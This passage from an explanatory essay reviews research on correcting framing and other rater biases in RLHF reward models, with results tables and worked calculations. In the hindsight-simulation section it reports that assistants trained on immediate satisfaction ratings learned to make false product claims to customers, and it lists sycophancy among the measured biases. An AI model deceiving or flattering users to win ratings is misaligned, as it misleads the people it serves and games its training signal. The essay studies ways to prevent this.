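*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, tests whether researchers can change how people choose without changing what they value. Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a grid game, where each move lost a point, a coin gained one and reaching the goal gained 50. People can compare paths by the points collected or by the quality of the decisions. A winning lottery ticket, for example, pays more than a losing one, but buying either may have been a bad decision.

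The researchers picked one of these standards and tried to get people to use it. They showed some participants each path's score on that standard, trained others to calculate it, and for others only reworded the question. For example, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended standard, compared with a control group:

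| Intervention | People per group | Judging by points | Judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the scores | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Train people, same game | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift | Not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training on decisions didn't carry over because it tired people out. Rewording the question also had an unintended effect in a version of the game with random teleports. A question meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up significantly changed only how much people judged by decisions.

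Showing raters the underlying figures looks like the most practical way to correct for framing. The scores in the game depended on the true reward, which a developer normally doesn't know, so the researchers treated that experiment as a proof of concept. But a developer who has the operation's record can easily show the counts of recoveries and complications next to both answers. Raters could then see that the answers state the same fact.

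Raters might still prefer the more favourable of two descriptions even when they know the two are equivalent. In the beef experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, few people changed their ratings after learning that the labels were equivalent.

Teaching raters about framing could also make them overcorrect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they knew their answers would train a system. A rater who had just had a lesson on framing might pick "10 have a complication" on principle. The lesson would also have to work on subjects it didn't cover, since raters see questions on subjects as different as surgery and pensions.

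Instead of asking raters "Which answer do you prefer?", a developer could ask "Which answer would give the patient a more accurate idea of the risk?" This might make pleasant wording less appealing, but the word "risk" could steer raters towards the complication figure.

A trial of any of these changes would have to be much larger than the game experiments. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the favourable frame's win rate from 55% to 50% would require about 1,600 independent comparisons in each group. The trial should also check the reward model trained on the ratings. When people in the game learned to judge by points, their choices matched the intended standard better, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed worse than the control group's.

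### Adding counterfactual pairs

A developer who already has the ratings can add artificial comparisons that teach the reward model to ignore a feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features whose biases they had measured. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The original preferred answer stayed preferred, so the feature appeared only in the rejected one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from a public chatbot site.

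On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the biased answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The paper describes these falls as 6.9% and 10.6%, but they are percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The average conceals large differences between the biases:

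| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the correction, the reward models chose sycophantic answers less often than people did and list-formatted answers about as often, so there was no excess preference for either to remove.

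The same could easily happen with frames. In the earlier audit example, the favourable answer won 220 of the 400 pairs that differed in framing, or 55%. If the answers are otherwise equal, adding 40 artificial pairs in which it loses would bring its win rate to exactly half. Adding 100 would bring it to 44%, replacing the reward for favourable framing with a penalty of about 0.24 points. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy would go from using the favourable frame half the time to about 8% of the time.

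Marking equivalent frames as tied would avoid this and would also be more accurate, because neither answer is worse. Developers usually train reward models on pairs with a winner, but they can enter a tied pair twice, with a different winner each time. The training loss for that pair is then lowest when the model gives both answers the same score.

However, adding ties only weakens a lean toward the favourable frame. If the developer added 400 tied pairs to the 400 real ones and counted each tie as half a win, the favourable frame would still win 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, that is enough to raise the ideal policy's use of the favourable frame from 50% to 73%.

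A third option is to copy each real pair, swap the frames and keep the same winner. If a clear answer saying "90 recover" beat a muddled one saying "10 have a complication", the clear answer in the copy would say "10 have a complication" and still win. The favourable frame would win 220 of the original pairs and 180 of the copies, exactly half of the combined set, and the reward model could still learn that clarity matters. The copies would be wrong wherever the frame was a good reason for the choice, for instance if it answered the patient's question more directly. A two-sided answer also contains more information than a one-sided one, so the developer shouldn't mark pairs that compare the two as tied or swap their frames.

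### Estimating the bias and removing it

Ferrara and colleagues leave the ratings as they are and change what the policy learns from them. Their method, BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO), adds a number to the usual formula for each rater's choices. For frames, it would be:

P(rater *k* prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B) + θₖ(*f*(A) − *f*(B))))

Here *r* is the policy's implicit reward, *f* is 1 for an answer in the favourable frame and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is how far rater *k* leans towards that frame. Training estimates θ and the policy together. The finished assistant uses only the policy, so the part of the preference that θ accounts for doesn't affect its answers.

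Suppose two answers are otherwise equal, the favourable one wins 55% of the time, and θ has reached 0.20. When the favourable answer wins, the lean partly explains the result, so the comparison gets a weight of 0.45. When the unfavourable answer wins, the result goes against the lean, so the comparison gets a weight of 0.55. Over 100 comparisons, the push towards the favourable frame is 55 × 0.45 and the push away from it is 45 × 0.55. Both equal 24.75, so the policy doesn't move. At the same point, ordinary DPO would weight every comparison at 0.5 and push the policy towards the favourable frame.

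Researchers can use the ratings to estimate how raters differ, provided the raters have judged some of the same pairs or are linked by a chain of raters with overlapping pairs. For example, a rater who picks the favourable frame 60% of the time leans about 0.4 points further towards it than one who picks it 50% of the time. But researchers can't use the ratings alone to distinguish a lean that all the raters share from a real improvement in the answers.

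In BA-DPO, the starting point determines how the shared preference is divided between θ and the policy. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, and every θ begins at zero. In the experiments, θ absorbed most of the shared preference before the policy did, so the trained policy stayed close to the starting model's behaviour.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this on the answers they had signed with names, where they had planted the raters' biases themselves. The table gives the probability of signing with each kind of name, using a single θ per bias for all raters:

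| Model | Kind of name | Before training | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Woman-coded | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Small | Black-coded | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Larger | Woman-coded | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Larger | Black-coded | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift, and a separate reward model scored its answers about as highly as DPO's. Giving each rater a separate θ made almost no difference to the policy, so a developer wouldn't need to know which rater made each choice.

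With real raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. Removing all of it might not have been better, because longer answers are sometimes better. BA-DPO also reduced the Markdown preference that DPO had left hidden in the implicit reward. The gap in predicting raters' choices fell from 6.6 percentage points to 0.4 or less in the small model, and by about half in the larger one. This is encouraging because the method might also reduce a hidden preference for one frame over another.

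BA-DPO removes only the biases that the developer declares, so using it on framing means declaring framing as an attribute. A program must also be able to detect that attribute in every answer. Counting words is easy, but recognising a favourable frame requires a classifier that can also tell a one-sided answer from a two-sided one. Pairs that the classifier missed would still train the policy on the raters' preference.

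A single θ would also be near zero, and correct nothing, if raters preferred one frame for questions about safety and the opposite frame for questions about risk. BA-DPO allows several attributes at once, so the developer could declare one for each kind of question.

Naming the frame as an attribute doesn't cover softened language, which would need its own attribute. Correcting for one feature can also make training favour another more strongly. R-DPO, an older method that corrects only for length, cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens at its published strength, but 70% of them had Markdown, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

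The starting point also matters more for frames than it did for names. Ferrara and colleagues made the small starting model use each group of names equally often. An assistant that already used the favourable frame in 90% of its answers would stay near 90% under BA-DPO, because the method prevents new drift but doesn't correct existing bias.

For old habits, the researchers suggest choosing a target rate and calculating the shift in reward needed to reach it:

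shift = β × (log-odds of the target rate − log-odds of the current rate)

A policy that uses the favourable frame 88% of the time has log-odds of 2.0. With β = 0.1, moving it to 50% requires a shift of −0.20, which cancels the original bonus. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the small DPO model, training it on its own answers with the names swapped and without ratings. The calculated shift reduced woman-coded names only from 96% to 74%. After they increased the shift to compensate, woman-coded names averaged 50% over three training runs.

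They also propose using a few raters known to be unbiased to estimate the bias that other raters share. In the case of framing, these might be raters who have seen the full counts, if a trial first showed that seeing the counts made raters indifferent to the framing.

### Rating after the outcome

Liang and colleagues delay the rating instead. In the simulated shop where satisfaction ratings had taught assistants to make false claims, their method, called hindsight simulation, has these steps:

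1. The customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the vacuum cleaner has the filter the customer needed.
3. The customer rates the conversation, knowing the outcome.
4. The assistant trains on these ratings with PPO or DPO, as usual.

The argument for this is that an assistant can influence what a customer expects, but not whether the product has a filter. Raising the customer's expectations earns a better rating if they rate the conversation before finding out, but not if they rate it afterwards. Simulating the outcome also means that nobody has to make a bad purchase to produce the training data.

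The table compares Llama-2-7B assistants trained with PPO on each kind of rating, and then the Llama-3-8B assistants that 200 real people used:

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer: utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| Simulated customer: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Real people: utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Real people: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
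| Real people: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A utility of 0.18 is a large improvement, but only slightly better than the 0 a customer would get by never buying anything. The simulation doesn't need to be very good, since utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes instead of a 70-billion-parameter one. The training also carried over to other tasks. Training on immediate ratings had lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on HaluEval's question-answering test to 50%, but the model scored 58% after hindsight training.

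In the shop, a customer who was falsely told that a product has a filter is clearly disappointed when she learns it has none, but a frame causes no such disappointment. If the patient would have had the operation anyway, her chance of a complication is the same whichever wording she read, so a rating based on the outcome gives no information about the wording.

Even when the frame changes decisions, its effect on outcomes is hard to detect. Suppose "90 recover" raises the share of patients who choose the operation from 50% to 60%, so that complications follow 6% of the conversations instead of 5%. A researcher would need about 8,100 conversations with each wording for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

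Ratings made with hindsight could even reward the wrong frame. Suppose that, compared with not having an operation, a complication would be 12 times as bad for a patient as a recovery would be good. If she has a 90% chance of recovery and a 10% chance of a complication, the operation would make her worse off on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3). But a rater who compared one simulated outcome with no operation would see her recover nine times out of ten, and each time would prefer the conversation that led to surgery. Because each comparison records only which conversation was better, the rare disaster counts no more than an ordinary recovery. If the favourable frame persuades more people to have the operation, training on these ratings would teach the assistant to use it.

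The developer could avoid this by showing the rater 100 simulated patients instead of one. The rater would see about 90 recoveries and 10 complications, much like seeing the counts before rating. Complications that appear late would still be a problem, because Liang and colleagues' proof that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones depends on the rater seeing far enough ahead.

Delayed ratings would be more useful where the wording itself changes the outcome, as in the flu vaccine study. Ratings from real patients a few days after the injection could teach an assistant when a kinder frame helps. Ratings from simulated patients could do so only if the simulation included how expectations affect symptoms.

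### Should equivalent frames always score the same?

Most of these corrections need a target. The obvious one is strict invariance, which means that a reward model gives equivalent framings the same score. This is easy to test, because any difference in score is an error. It would also stop training from turning raters' slight preference for kind wording into a habit in the assistant that pushes undecided people in the same direction.

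But a frame can carry real information, as the leakage account holds. Under strict invariance, a rater's preference for "90 recover" would count as a bias even if the rater chose it because they knew the operation was unusually safe. An assistant would also get no credit for answering a question about risk with the complication figure.

Scoring two frames equally wouldn't make a model use them equally often either, because it would keep the habits it started with. A developer might therefore set a target of 50% for each frame. Ferrara and colleagues argue that a target rate makes sense for a name in a signature, where the fair rate is one half, but not for length, which has no fair value. Frames seem closer to length, because one frame is sometimes better than the other.

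Choosing between the two frames at random, with equal probability, could also mislead people. In the earlier example, half of all operations are safer than the usual treatment. Patients who interpreted the assistant's wording as they would the surgeon's would estimate a 67% chance that their operation was one of the safer ones after reading the favourable frame, and a 25% chance after reading the unfavourable one. The correct estimate is 50% in both cases.

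The developer could avoid most of these problems by requiring equal scores only when both answers suit the question and say how the operation compares with the usual treatment. For example, one answer might say that 90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication, compared with 85 in 100 for the usual treatment, and the other that 10 in 100 have a serious complication, compared with 15 in 100. Both answers state the comparison, so the choice of frame adds little information. If raters still preferred the favourable version, its tone would more likely be the reason, and the developer could use the size of that preference as the estimate of θ. Where an answer leaves the comparison out, rewarding the assistant for adding it would help the patient more than changing the frame would.
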